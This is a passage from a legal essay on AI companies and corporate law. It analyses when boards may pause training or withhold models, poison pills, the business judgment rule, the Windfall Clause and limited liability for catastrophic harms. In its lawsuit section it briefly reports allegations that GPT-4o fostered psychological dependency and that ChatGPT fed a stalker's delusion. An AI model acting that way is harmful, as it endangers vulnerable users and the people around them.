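A third group of objections concerns freedom of contract. In *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, Wishnick (2012) accepts the decision to cancel the pill but objects to the language about profit. He imagines a company, megslist, whose charter promises to maximise shareholder value except that employees will work only three days a week. An investor, zBay, reads the charter and agrees to it. Taken literally, the sentence about "Inc." would void the three-day week, although both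 sides wanted it. Wishnick would make profit maximisation a default rule that companies could change, partly because judges, scholars and businesspeople disagree about what companies are for and could learn from experiments.

Wishnick responds to the objection that a uniform rule spares investors from checking each company's purpose. He argues that investors in private companies already check carefully, and that Delaware could require a label such as "nm", for "nonmaximizing", after the company's name. He also argues that courts can treat the passage on profit as unnecessary to the decision, because the lack of a real threat and the wish to punish eBay were each enough to defeat the pill.

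His hypothetical is a good argument against extending the ruling. The most important difference from the actual case is that craigslist had no such clause in its charter and Newmark had not obtained eBay's consent to put the community first. Wishnick calls this Newmark's error. In 2013 Delaware gave founders another option by creating the public benefit corporation. The craigslist ruling leaves open what would happen to an ordinary corporation whose investors had knowingly agreed to a lower return.

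### A poison pill for a safety culture

Suppose two founders together own 45% of an ordinary Delaware corporation that develops AI models. A large technology company with models of its own owns 30%, and employees own the other 25%. The founders refuse to release any model until outside testers have approved it. The technology company wants faster releases and offers to buy the employees' shares, which would raise its stake to 55%. The founders, who control the board, adopt a poison pill to block the purchases, and the technology company sues.

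The founders would have to justify the pill under enhanced scrutiny. If they testified only that safety matters more than shareholders' returns, they would probably lose, as Newmark and Buckmaster did. Their chances would depend on what they could prove about each part of the test.

| What the founders must show | Evidence that would probably fail | Evidence that could succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
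| A real threat | The investor might buy shares from their heirs one day | The investor is making offers now and could reach 55% |
| A distinctive culture | Speeches about responsibility | Written release rules that have delayed models, and the test results behind them |
| Value for shareholders | A statement that returns come second | Customers who chose the company for its testing, and estimates of the losses it avoids |
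| A proper motive | Emails about punishing the investor | Minutes from before the vote that compare the pill with other options |
| A proportionate response | A permanent pill that also keeps the investor from selling | A one-year pill that blocks a purchase of control but lets the investor sell |

Craigslist's defence was weakest on shareholder value, where an AI company may have a stronger argument. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that a young company with little cash may not survive the lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity that unsafe AI can bring. The founders would not have to prove that caution always raises the company's value. Weiss gives the example of a company worth $100 million considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. The expected gain is $5 million, so directors could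 choose the feature for the shareholders' benefit while knowing that it might reduce the company's value.

In an ordinary dispute over a safety feature, such an estimate would usually be more than enough. In a dispute over a poison pill, a judge would examine the evidence behind the estimate. The judge might also treat the outside testing as ordinary quality control, much as Chandler treated free advertisements as a sales tactic. The founders would therefore need evidence that the testing gave the company an advantage its rivals lacked and that the investor would end the testing.

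The founders would also have to believe the business case they wrote. If they privately expected the testing to leave shareholders worse off, they could not safely use that case to defend the poison pill. Chandler watched the witnesses and concluded that the craigslist "culture" was a fiction invoked for the trial. Weiss warns that managers who mislead investors about how they weigh safety against returns could commit securities fraud.

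Founders can better protect the culture before they take an investor's money. eBay lost its challenge to the staggered board partly because it had agreed to give up its veto if it competed with craigslist. Weiss suggests that founders could also ask investors to promise not to sue over safety decisions. Delaware courts have enforced some such promises, but the promise must be reasonable and tailored to a specific transaction, and it cannot excuse an intentional breach of duty. A promise never to challenge any safety decision would probably be too broad, and a court would be more likely to enforce a promise not to challenge a poison pill whose terms the investor had already seen. Even that promise would not protect founders who deliberately sacrificed the shareholders' returns.

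Weiss also thinks such lawsuits are unlikely at start-ups, because venture capitalists who sue founders find it harder to attract other founders. This is less reassuring when the investor is a large technology company with a competing product, as eBay was.

If the founders lost, a court that followed the craigslist ruling would cancel the pill and leave the release rules in place. The investor could then buy the employees' shares, elect a new board and change the rules itself.

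## Whether a board may pause training or withhold a model

In most decisions to hold back an AI model, the directors will hear from the company's safety staff, consider the cost and vote, without using a poison pill. A shareholder who objects must overcome the business judgment rule, the presumption that keeps courts from second-guessing directors. Judges developed the rule in disputes over mergers, executive pay and baseball, and they would apply the same tests to a decision to stop training a model.

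### What the shareholder must plead

The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz, a powerful Hollywood agent, as its president in October 1995 and dismissed him fourteen months later. His contract entitled him to severance worth about $130 million. In January 1997 shareholders brought a derivative suit, claiming that the directors had breached their duties by approving the contract and the payment. The litigation lasted more than nine years.

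In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder complaint, although Chief Justice Norman Veasey wrote that the board's procedures, as the shareholders described them, seemed "casual, if not sloppy and perfunctory". The shareholders had not stated particular facts that cast reasonable doubt on the directors' independence or on their use of business judgment. The court gave them another chance to do so.

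In most lawsuits, plaintiffs can outline a claim and then obtain documents from the other side, but in a derivative suit they need particular facts first. Veasey pointed to a Delaware statute that lets shareholders inspect company records if they have a proper purpose and identify the documents precisely. The Disney shareholders made such a request, and in 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed their new complaint to proceed.

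A shareholder who objected to a training pause would start by asking for the minutes and the safety reports behind the decision. In 2025 Delaware's legislature largely limited such requests to formal records, so the wording of the minutes now matters even more. The shareholder will struggle to plead a claim if the minutes record a discussion of test results, lawsuits and customers, but will have some basis for one if they record only that the directors felt a duty to humanity.

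### How directors lose the presumption

A shareholder can rebut the business judgment presumption by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The directors must then usually prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company. This test is awkward to apply to a pause in training, because a pause involves no price and no counterparty.

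The Disney shareholders tried to show a conflict of interest by arguing that Michael Eisner, the chief executive and an old friend of Ovitz, wanted a lavish contract for Ovitz so that he could seek a larger one himself. The courts found this illogical because Eisner held options on several million Disney shares, and issuing more options to Ovitz would have reduced their value. The same reasoning helps most directors who order a pause, since they usually own shares and lose money along with other shareholders. It would not help a director who had invested in a rival developer that stood to gain customers from the delay.

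*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is an example of directors failing to inform themselves before approving a sale. According to the opinion in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, chose a price of $55 a share without a valuation and proposed it to a buyer. He then called a Saturday board meeting without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes, and the board approved the sale within about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

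The price was well above the $38 the shares had been trading at, and holders of nearly 70% of the shares later voted for the sale. The court found the directors grossly negligent anyway, because they had not learned how Van Gorkom arrived at the price or what the company was worth.

An AI company's directors should find out what the safety tests showed, what a delay would cost and whether a limited release would solve the problem. In *Brehm*, the court required directors to consider only the important facts that were reasonably available. The *Van Gorkom* court stressed that Trans Union had faced no emergency. A board that learned overnight that hackers were using its model to attack a power grid could act on much less information, especially if it met again soon afterwards to review the decision.

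Directors may also rely in good faith on experts whom they or the company chose with reasonable care. Disney's board had used a pay consultant, Graef Crystal, who later said nobody had added up what Ovitz's severance might cost and that he wished they had. The court held that his regret did not remove the directors' protection. A board could likewise rely on a competent evaluator's warning that a model was dangerous, even if later tests showed the model was harmless. The directors would need other advice about the cost of waiting, because expertise in biological weapons does not qualify someone to estimate lost sales.

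Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the only case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for breaching their duty of care, and doubts that a court would do so on the same facts today.

The most serious risk for a board that acts out of concern for the public is a finding of bad faith. In *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. The plaintiff must prove something worse, such as that the directors intended to harm the company or deliberately pursued a purpose other than its best interests.

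After a 37-day trial, the Disney shareholders failed to prove that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors had believed that Michael Ovitz would help the company. Investors had apparently agreed, since Disney's market value rose by more than $1 billion on the day the company announced his appointment.

### Rational purposes and waste

If the presumption stands, the directors need only a rational business purpose. The court does not ask whether their decision was wise or even reasonable. "Courts do not measure, weigh or quantify directors' judgments," Veasey wrote in *Brehm*.

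An Illinois appeals court applied this test very generously in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). Bainbridge's chapter *Why Didn't the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?* treats the case as the classic example of the rule. Philip Wrigley owned about 80% of the Chicago Cubs, a Delaware corporation, and refused to install lights at the team's stadium. The other nineteen major-league teams all played night games, and the Cubs' baseball operations lost money from 1961 to 1965. A minority shareholder sued to make the directors install lights. He said Wrigley believed baseball belonged in the daytime, worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood, and had admitted he had no interest in whether the team would profit from them.

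The judges upheld the dismissal of the suit and suggested business reasons for not holding night games. If the neighbourhood declined, fans might stay away and the stadium might lose value. The judges also noted that the shareholder had not alleged that night games would bring in more than they cost overall. They held that directors need not copy their competitors, and an AI company's board could argue the same if every rival had already released a comparable model.

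*Shlensky* is the most helpful precedent for a cautious board, but it does not bind Delaware's courts, and it was decided 38 years before the *Disney* court defined bad faith. The Illinois judges looked mainly for fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. A Delaware judge today would also ask whether the directors were trying to benefit the company, and might be less willing to supply a business reason for them if they had disclaimed one.

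A shareholder can also claim waste, which means an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company received adequate value. A transfer that serves no corporate purpose is in effect a gift and can qualify as waste. But the claim fails if the company receives something substantial and the directors honestly think the deal is worthwhile.

Courts have applied this test leniently even when a board gave up obvious savings. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a waste claim against directors who had paid executive bonuses without adopting a plan that could have made them tax-deductible. Open Casebook mentions a New York case in which the directors of American Express were not held liable for giving up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money, with no convincing benefit in return.

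A pause does not fit the definition of waste well, because the company gives nothing away. It keeps its chips and unfinished model and can resume training later. Deleting a finished model would come closer to waste, particularly if the company could have stored it safely at little cost. So would paying for years of computing capacity that the directors never intended to use and could have resold.

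### Damages and charter clauses

A shareholder who proves that directors breached their duty of care may still recover no damages from them, because many corporate charters waive damages for such breaches. Where a charter has this clause, a court will usually dismiss a damages claim that alleges only carelessness, but the clause does not stop the court from issuing an injunction.

The clause does not cover bad faith, and the *Disney* court noted that Delaware law also bars a company from reimbursing directors for liability or legal expenses that result from it. Insurance might still pay some of these costs. A shareholder's lawyers have a strong incentive to describe a pause as a deliberate sacrifice of the company's interests, because they will probably recover no money if they call it careless.

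Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies exempt senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not in derivative suits. A chief executive who halted training without consulting the board could therefore face a claim for gross negligence that directors would have escaped had they made the same decision.

### Three decisions

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation develops AI models. It has no controlling shareholder, most of its directors are independent, and its charter contains the usual clause.

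| What the board does | Likely claim | Probable result | Realistic remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds a model for six months, citing liability and reputation | Carelessness or waste | Early dismissal | None; shareholders can sell or vote against the directors |
| Pauses training indefinitely, citing commercial and humanitarian reasons | Bad faith | Dismissal, unless the commercial reasons look like a pretence | A settlement that requires regular reviews |
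| Gives up frontier work for humanity's sake and admits that shareholders will lose | Bad faith, and perhaps waste | The shareholder probably wins | A declaration of breach or an order to reconsider |

The six-month delay is easy to defend, because AI companies already face lawsuits over what their models have done. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o encouraged psychological dependency and that OpenAI refused its safety team's request for more testing time so it could launch before a competitor. Seven more suits followed a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier, but its leaders had decided not to alert the authorities.

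Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports another suit, by a woman who says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and did not warn the people named in his chats. Florida's attorney general also announced a subpoena after a gunman allegedly used ChatGPT in connection with a mass shooting. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but a company's liability for harm to the public does not depend on its legal form, so the directors of an ordinary corporation could cite the same cases as a reason to delay a model.

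A shareholder who argued that the board had exaggerated the danger would be disputing its business judgment. That challenge would fail even if the model later proved safe, because courts judge directors on what they knew when they voted.

The indefinite pause is harder to judge. The minutes might show that the directors feared an accident that could ruin the company and also wanted to protect the public. Wanting to protect the public does not make their fear for the company false, and even on Strine's strict view, the decision is lawful if they honestly expect the company to gain from it.

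The shareholder would look for evidence that the directors added the commercial reasons after deciding to pause. Emails showing that they had settled on a pause for humanity's sake before their lawyers wrote a memo about legal risk would be damaging. A fear of lawsuits may also become much less persuasive after a year if rivals have released similar models without trouble and customers are leaving. If the directors refused to reconsider the pause, it would be easier to argue that they were ignoring their duty. They can reduce that risk by setting a review date and stating the conditions for resuming training.

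If such a case survived a motion to dismiss, it would probably settle. A judge would be very reluctant to order a company to train a model and then have to supervise the work. Damages would also be hard to prove, because the shareholder would have to estimate what an unbuilt model would have earned, minus the cost of building it and adjusted for the risk of a disaster. In a settlement, the company might agree to regular reviews and pay the shareholder's lawyers.

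In the third case, the directors' admission that the company will never gain supplies most of the shareholder's argument, because it comes close to the *Disney* court's example of bad faith. The admission might also excuse the shareholder from first asking the board to sue, since directors who face a substantial likelihood of liability cannot consider such a request impartially. Stout would have called the decision lawful, but a Delaware judge would be more likely to follow Strine.

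The remedy would still be modest. Bainbridge notes that very few courts have held directors liable for failing to maximise shareholder value, and damages would be as speculative here as for the indefinite pause. A court could declare a breach and tell the board to decide again for a proper reason, but the directors could then repeat the decision if they honestly saw some benefit to the company. Shareholders who wanted the frontier work to resume might do better to elect a new board. They would also get a vote if the directors tried to dissolve the company or sell substantially all its assets, but not if the company only stopped training models.

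At a public benefit corporation, the same admission would do much less harm, because the directors could defend themselves by showing that they had weighed the shareholders' loss against the company's stated mission.

### Why purpose matters more than cost

Suppose one board gives up $5 billion by delaying a model that it thinks could expose the company to ruinous lawsuits, while another gives up $50 million by turning away a customer and records that it expects no benefit to the company. The first decision is much easier to defend, even though it sacrifices a hundred times as much money. The second board might defend its decision as a reasonable act of charity, but courts have usually upheld corporate gifts on the theory that generosity helps the company, and this board has recorded that it expects no such benefit.

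The reason is that judges are better at assessing motives than business decisions. They cannot reliably forecast the profits from a new product, and they know that a risk that turned out badly will look foolish afterwards. They have far more practice in deciding whether a witness is telling the truth about a motive. Also, if directors had to pay for every costly mistake, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

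The cost of a decision still counts as evidence, and a very large sacrifice with a very thin explanation may persuade a judge that the explanation is false. Veasey wrote that the size of Ovitz's payout "pushes the envelope of judicial respect" for directors' decisions.

One objection is that this rewards boards for hiding their motives. If two boards made the same decision for the same humanitarian reason, the one that left that reason out of its minutes on its lawyers' advice would be legally safer than the one that stated it openly. This might also harm the public, because if a developer says it delayed a model for commercial reasons, regulators and rival companies may not realise that its directors thought the model was dangerous.

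The usual answer is that a board takes a risk by hiding its real motive. Directors may have to testify under oath, as Newmark and Buckmaster did in the craigslist case, and a false explanation to investors can be securities fraud. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* adds that Delaware courts always review directors under a more forgiving standard than the standard of conduct directors are supposed to meet. On this view, a dishonest board breaches its duty even if no court finds out. Courts accept this gap because they would otherwise have to hold a trial whenever a shareholder suspected a hidden motive.

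This explains why courts tolerate some pretence, but boards still have an incentive to pretend. The objection is therefore right about boards that see no benefit to the company. It matters less for boards with mixed motives, which can record all of them honestly. The same deference protects a board that releases a risky model and cites competition as its reason, so the business judgment rule does not favour caution over speed.

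### Promising AI profits in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of these rules for AI companies, concluded that directors could lawfully sign a promise to give humanity part of any enormous future profits. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been interested in asking AI companies for such a promise. O'Keefe, a lawyer, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* that they had done little with the idea because of legal uncertainty, mainly over "the fiduciary duty question".

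In the illustrative version, the amount a company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world product | Share it must donate |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profit.

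Delaware courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations as a guide to whether a corporate gift is reasonable. The limit was 10% of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, but the courts do not treat it as a strict ceiling. In one case, the Court of Chancery approved a settlement that included a company's gift to a museum without resolving the parties' dispute over whether the gift was 7% of net income or more than 15%. Donations under the Windfall Clause could still be well above the guide, since a company whose profits reached 10% of gross world product would owe about 18% of them.

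O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signs it. They assume that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave that year. They compare the promise to stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody could have counted on that when Facebook was worth about $100 million.

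The legal principle is sound, since courts do judge directors on what they knew at the time, but the cost estimate is less secure. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the standard way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1. That gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion, more than two and a half times Gilead's donations. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance. At 20%, even their own method gives about $13 billion, so a company that waits until enormous profits look likely will find the promise much harder to justify.

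The comparison with stock options is imperfect too, because a company grants options in return for work. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company would also get something for its promise, including goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. They acknowledge that a court might depart from precedent when faced with such an unusual contract. The earlier, shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), does not include this caution.

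A board that pauses training today cannot use the same argument, because it gives up revenue immediately. But a board could instead promise in advance to pause if a future model failed a particular safety test. If the directors thought failure unlikely, the expected cost would be small when they made the promise, and the company might gain customers' trust. If a model later failed the test, the directors would have to make a new business judgment if the promise were only a company policy. Under a binding contract, they could also point to the cost of breaking it.

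### Models that developers have held back

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, restricts access to its Mythos models. Its directors may weigh public safety against profit, so the decision does not show what an ordinary corporation's board would do.

Ordinary corporations have also held models back. Alphabet at first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only through a server it controlled. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* notes that Alphabet consulted more than 50 outside experts before the release. Meta announced in 2023 that it would not release Voicebox, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording, because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for several months in 2019.

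None of these three decisions is a strong test of the law. GPT-2 and Voicebox were research projects and not major sources of income. Keeping control of AlphaFold 3 also suited Alphabet's drug-discovery business, so its shareholders had little reason to complain.

A refusal to serve a large customer has drawn more criticism. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful use of its models, including in weapons that would act without a human decision, but Anthropic kept its limits. In *AI Guardrails and Corporate Governance* (2026), Betsy Atkins, an experienced company director, asks where a board should draw the line between its values and its duty of loyalty to shareholders. She worries that such limits could shrink the company's market.

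Atkins does not discuss Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a direct answer to her argument. The argument applies better to Microsoft or Alphabet, where a shareholder might raise it against the same refusal. Directors there would need a business reason for refusing, such as the risk that an unreliable model would kill the wrong people and destroy other customers' trust.

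No shareholder appears to have sued an AI company's directors for withholding a model, pausing training or refusing a customer on safety grounds. In recent suits, shareholders have instead complained of too little caution. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026) describes a shareholder's suit, filed on 30 June 2026, alleging that Microsoft's directors knowingly allowed the company to infringe copyright while developing its AI products. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) reports a similar suit filed in April 2026, in which an Adobe shareholder sued the chief executive and thirteen other current and former officers and directors for breach of duty and waste, among other claims.

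The absence of lawsuits over pausing training or withholding a model is only weak evidence that doing so is legally safe. Few companies have yet made a sacrifice large enough to be worth suing over, and some boards may have avoided one for fear of a lawsuit. But a director worried about being sued can currently find more examples of shareholders objecting to legal risks a company took than to profits it gave up for safety.

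## The long-term-value case for spending on safety

Directors who delay a model are on their safest legal ground when they expect the delay to benefit the company eventually. Enlightened shareholder value generalises this reasoning. It holds that directors should serve shareholders over the long term, and should consider employees, customers and the public to the extent that doing so helps shareholders. At an AI company, this can justify a lot of spending on safety, but not all the spending that would be worthwhile for the public, because the company would bear only part of the damage from a very large disaster.

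### Jensen's rule for trade-offs

The economist Michael Jensen objected that stakeholder theory has no way to weigh one group against another. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, an article from the early 2000s, he proposed a version that does, which he called "enlightened value maximization". Managers would still study everyone who can help or harm the firm, but they would settle every trade-off by choosing whatever adds most to the firm's long-run value. A company would raise its engineers' pay, for instance, as long as the better work and lower turnover were worth more than the raise.

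Suppose a developer can buy extra safety tests for $20 million. If the tests would save the company $30 million in lawsuits, shareholder primacy, enlightened shareholder value and stakeholder theory all support buying them. If they would save the company only $5 million but spare strangers $100 million in fraud losses, only stakeholder theory supports buying them.

Enlightened shareholder value therefore shares its goal with shareholder primacy rather than with stakeholder theory. It differs from shareholder primacy mainly in what directors should consider when pursuing that goal. Even that difference is small, since Milton Friedman accepted that spending money on a local community could help a company attract good employees.

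### Section 172 in Britain

Britain has written the idea into statute. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director must act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so he must "have regard" to six matters:

- the likely long-term consequences of a decision
- the interests of employees
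- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between shareholders

The goal is the shareholders' benefit, and directors are to consider the six matters in pursuing it. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must do more than pay lip service to these matters, but a director who acts in good faith is not liable for overlooking something that would not have changed the decision.

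Section 172 also lets a company adopt purposes other than its shareholders' benefit, which its directors must then pursue. According to the notes, any company may have such "unselfish" objectives. The founders of a British AI company could therefore make public safety one of its purposes from the start, which would give its directors a much better defence than Newmark and Buckmaster had in the craigslist case.

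Shareholders of companies without such a purpose have found the duty very hard to enforce. ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London to let it sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf over their handling of climate risk. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) refused in May and again in July after a hearing. Both sides agreed that climate change posed serious and foreseeable risks to Shell, but Trower called balancing such risks "a classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere" (quoted in the Law Gazette). As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explains, a court will intervene only if the directors had no reasonable basis for thinking that their actions served the company.

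A charity with 27 shares was a weak claimant, and a large pension fund might present better evidence of how the directors reached their decision. It would still need the court's permission to continue the claim, which Trower said was appropriate only in "limited and restricted circumstances". Employees and neighbours, whose interests directors must consider, cannot bring such a claim unless they own shares.

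### Whether the rule changes decisions

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022) argue in *Does Enlightened Shareholder Value Add Value?* that, as a rule for directors, enlightened shareholder value adds almost nothing to ordinary shareholder value. They identify four conditions under which the two rules would always lead to the same decision: directors take full account of the long term, directors are well informed, courts defer to directors' judgment, and outsiders judge a company by how it treats people rather than by how it describes its purpose. They then ask whether enlightened shareholder value would help if any of these conditions failed.

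If directors are short-sighted, their incentives are probably the cause, and telling them to think ahead will not change those incentives. Bebchuk and colleagues would redesign executive pay instead. For instance, adding a line about the community to Sundar Pichai's legal duties would not change the part of his Alphabet pay that depends on shareholder returns.

If directors are badly informed, a general reminder will not correct their estimates. A director who believes that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster will still believe it after reading section 172. A briefing from the company's safety staff would do more to correct that estimate. Bebchuk and colleagues also ask why a statute should remind directors about employees and the environment but not about brands or research, which are just as hard to value.

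The rule isn't needed to give legal cover to directors who privately want to help the public at shareholders' expense, because the business judgment rule already protects them as long as they can describe some long-term benefit. Finally, the rule might improve the image of business and so reduce demand for regulation. Bebchuk and colleagues think that people who care about the public should see this as a reason to oppose it, because companies would escape binding rules without behaving any better.

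Their argument is persuasive about directors who understand the law. It is weaker if Hart and Zingales are right that boards misjudge what the law requires, since a clearer statute might then change some decisions.

Bebchuk and colleagues also criticise the "win-win illusion", the belief that shareholders and everyone else nearly always gain together. In 2019 more than 180 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, promising to deliver value to all stakeholders. The association later said that these groups' interests may compete in the short term but are "inseparable in the long term". Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a company could take every profitable opportunity to treat people better and still be able to help them further at its shareholders' expense. Similarly, an AI developer that has run every safety test likely to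 pay for itself may still be able to make the public safer by waiting another six months, at its shareholders' expense.

### Five ways that safety can pay

A board that wants a business reason for a safety measure can argue that the measure will prevent lawsuits, attract customers, help with recruitment, forestall regulation or keep the company in business. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

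Liability gives boards the most concrete reason to spend on safety, because juries have begun to return verdicts over harmful product design and families have sued over what chatbots told their users. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta was too small to justify much delay on its own, although thousands like it would. BP's loss of market value after the Deepwater Horizon explosion is a better guide to what a single disaster can cost. Speaking openly about danger can also create legal risk. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document describing a company to potential buyers of its shares, Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, quotes the warning as an example of the company's unusual candour.

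Customers may prefer a developer they trust, and Anthropic's prospectus presents safety as a draw for businesses. This is plausible for features that protect the customer, such as models that follow instructions reliably and resist hackers. A bank has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards that make a model harder to use as a weapon against strangers.

Anthropic also warned investors that its safety choices could drive customers away. After it refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Other customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their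 contracts.

Anthropic's sales are poor evidence either way. Its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, despite the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this growth disappointing by the company's standards and attributes it to how its models compared with its rivals' at the time. If he is right, customers were responding mostly to performance. Mowshowitz also thinks that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company would have had less reason to do that if it had been confident that investors saw safety as profitable.

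The evidence that spending on safety helps a developer recruit is indirect. Bebchuk and colleagues cite research by Alex Edmans, a finance professor, that found an association between employees' satisfaction and shareholders' returns. That research covers companies in general, and an association does not show that treating employees better always raises returns. A developer that delays a model might attract researchers who care about safety but lose others who want their work released.

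Supporters of enlightened shareholder value have long argued that responsible companies can avoid strict regulation. In 1971 the Committee for Economic Development, a think tank founded by business leaders, warned that companies depend on society's goodwill because the public can put pressure on governments. The benefit to a single AI developer is doubtful, because it would pay for its own restraint while any lighter regulation would also benefit its rivals.

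Restraint can also provoke the government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In August 2026 a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

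A prospectus is imperfect evidence for all of this. Companies use it to sell shares, so they have a reason to praise their products, and they list risks broadly to protect themselves from claims that they misled investors. Anthropic's warnings show that its lawyers considered these costs possible, but they don't show that the costs are likely.

The largest benefit of spending on safety could be the company's own survival. The big developers are in less danger from ordinary lawsuits than the young companies Weiss had in mind. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so a disaster that stopped its sales for long could still be fatal. A long voluntary pause could be dangerous for the same reason, so survival is a stronger argument for short delays and cheap precautions than for giving up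 frontier work.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A company with no debts is worth V = $1,000 billion. Delaying its next model would cost it C = $10 billion, about eight weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The delay would make a disaster that destroys the company d = 0.5 percentage points less likely.

The expected gain to the company is d multiplied by V:

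0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion

This is less than the $10 billion cost, so a board that cared only about long-term value would not delay. The delay would break even if it reduced the chance of disaster by C ÷ V, which is 1 percentage point.

Now suppose that the disaster would also do H = $20,000 billion of harm to people outside the company. The delay then saves them an expected 0.005 × $20,000 billion = $100 billion. Society as a whole gains $105 billion for a cost of $10 billion, and the delay is worthwhile whenever d is greater than C ÷ (V + H).

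| Harm to others (H) | Reduction in risk at which the company breaks even | Reduction in risk at which society breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 point | 1 point |
| $1,000 billion | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| $20,000 billion | 1 point | About 0.05 points |

As the harm to others grows, smaller reductions in risk justify a delay from society's point of view, but the reduction the company needs to break even stays the same. In the last row, a company guided by long-term value will release the model in many cases where society would be far better off if it waited.

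The example leaves out customers' losses while they wait for the model. With d at 0.5 points, the delay would still be worthwhile for society unless those losses exceeded $95 billion.

### Limited liability

For smaller accidents, the law can solve this problem by making the company pay for the harm. If the company expected courts to make it pay in full for $300 billion of damage, it would have as much reason to prevent the accident as the potential victims would.

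But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. A company worth $1,000 billion cannot pay $20,000 billion. In the example, the disaster has already destroyed the company, so even a judgment for the full amount would take nothing more from the shareholders. They would keep all the extra profit if an early release went well, but bear less than 5% of the total loss if it ended in disaster. The long-term-value argument therefore works well for harms the company could pay for, and weakens as the possible harm exceeds the company's value by more.

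Insurance could partly close the gap. An insurer that had to cover the $20 trillion would charge riskier companies higher premiums, so they would pay some of the cost before anything went wrong. According to Nolan, however, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Chakravorti makes a related criticism of the prospectus. About 30% of it deals with risk, but he points out that it covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders and omits how the company's products could harm everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover those harms. Such a statement would give regulators and the public useful information, but it would not make an ordinary company pay for the harms it described.

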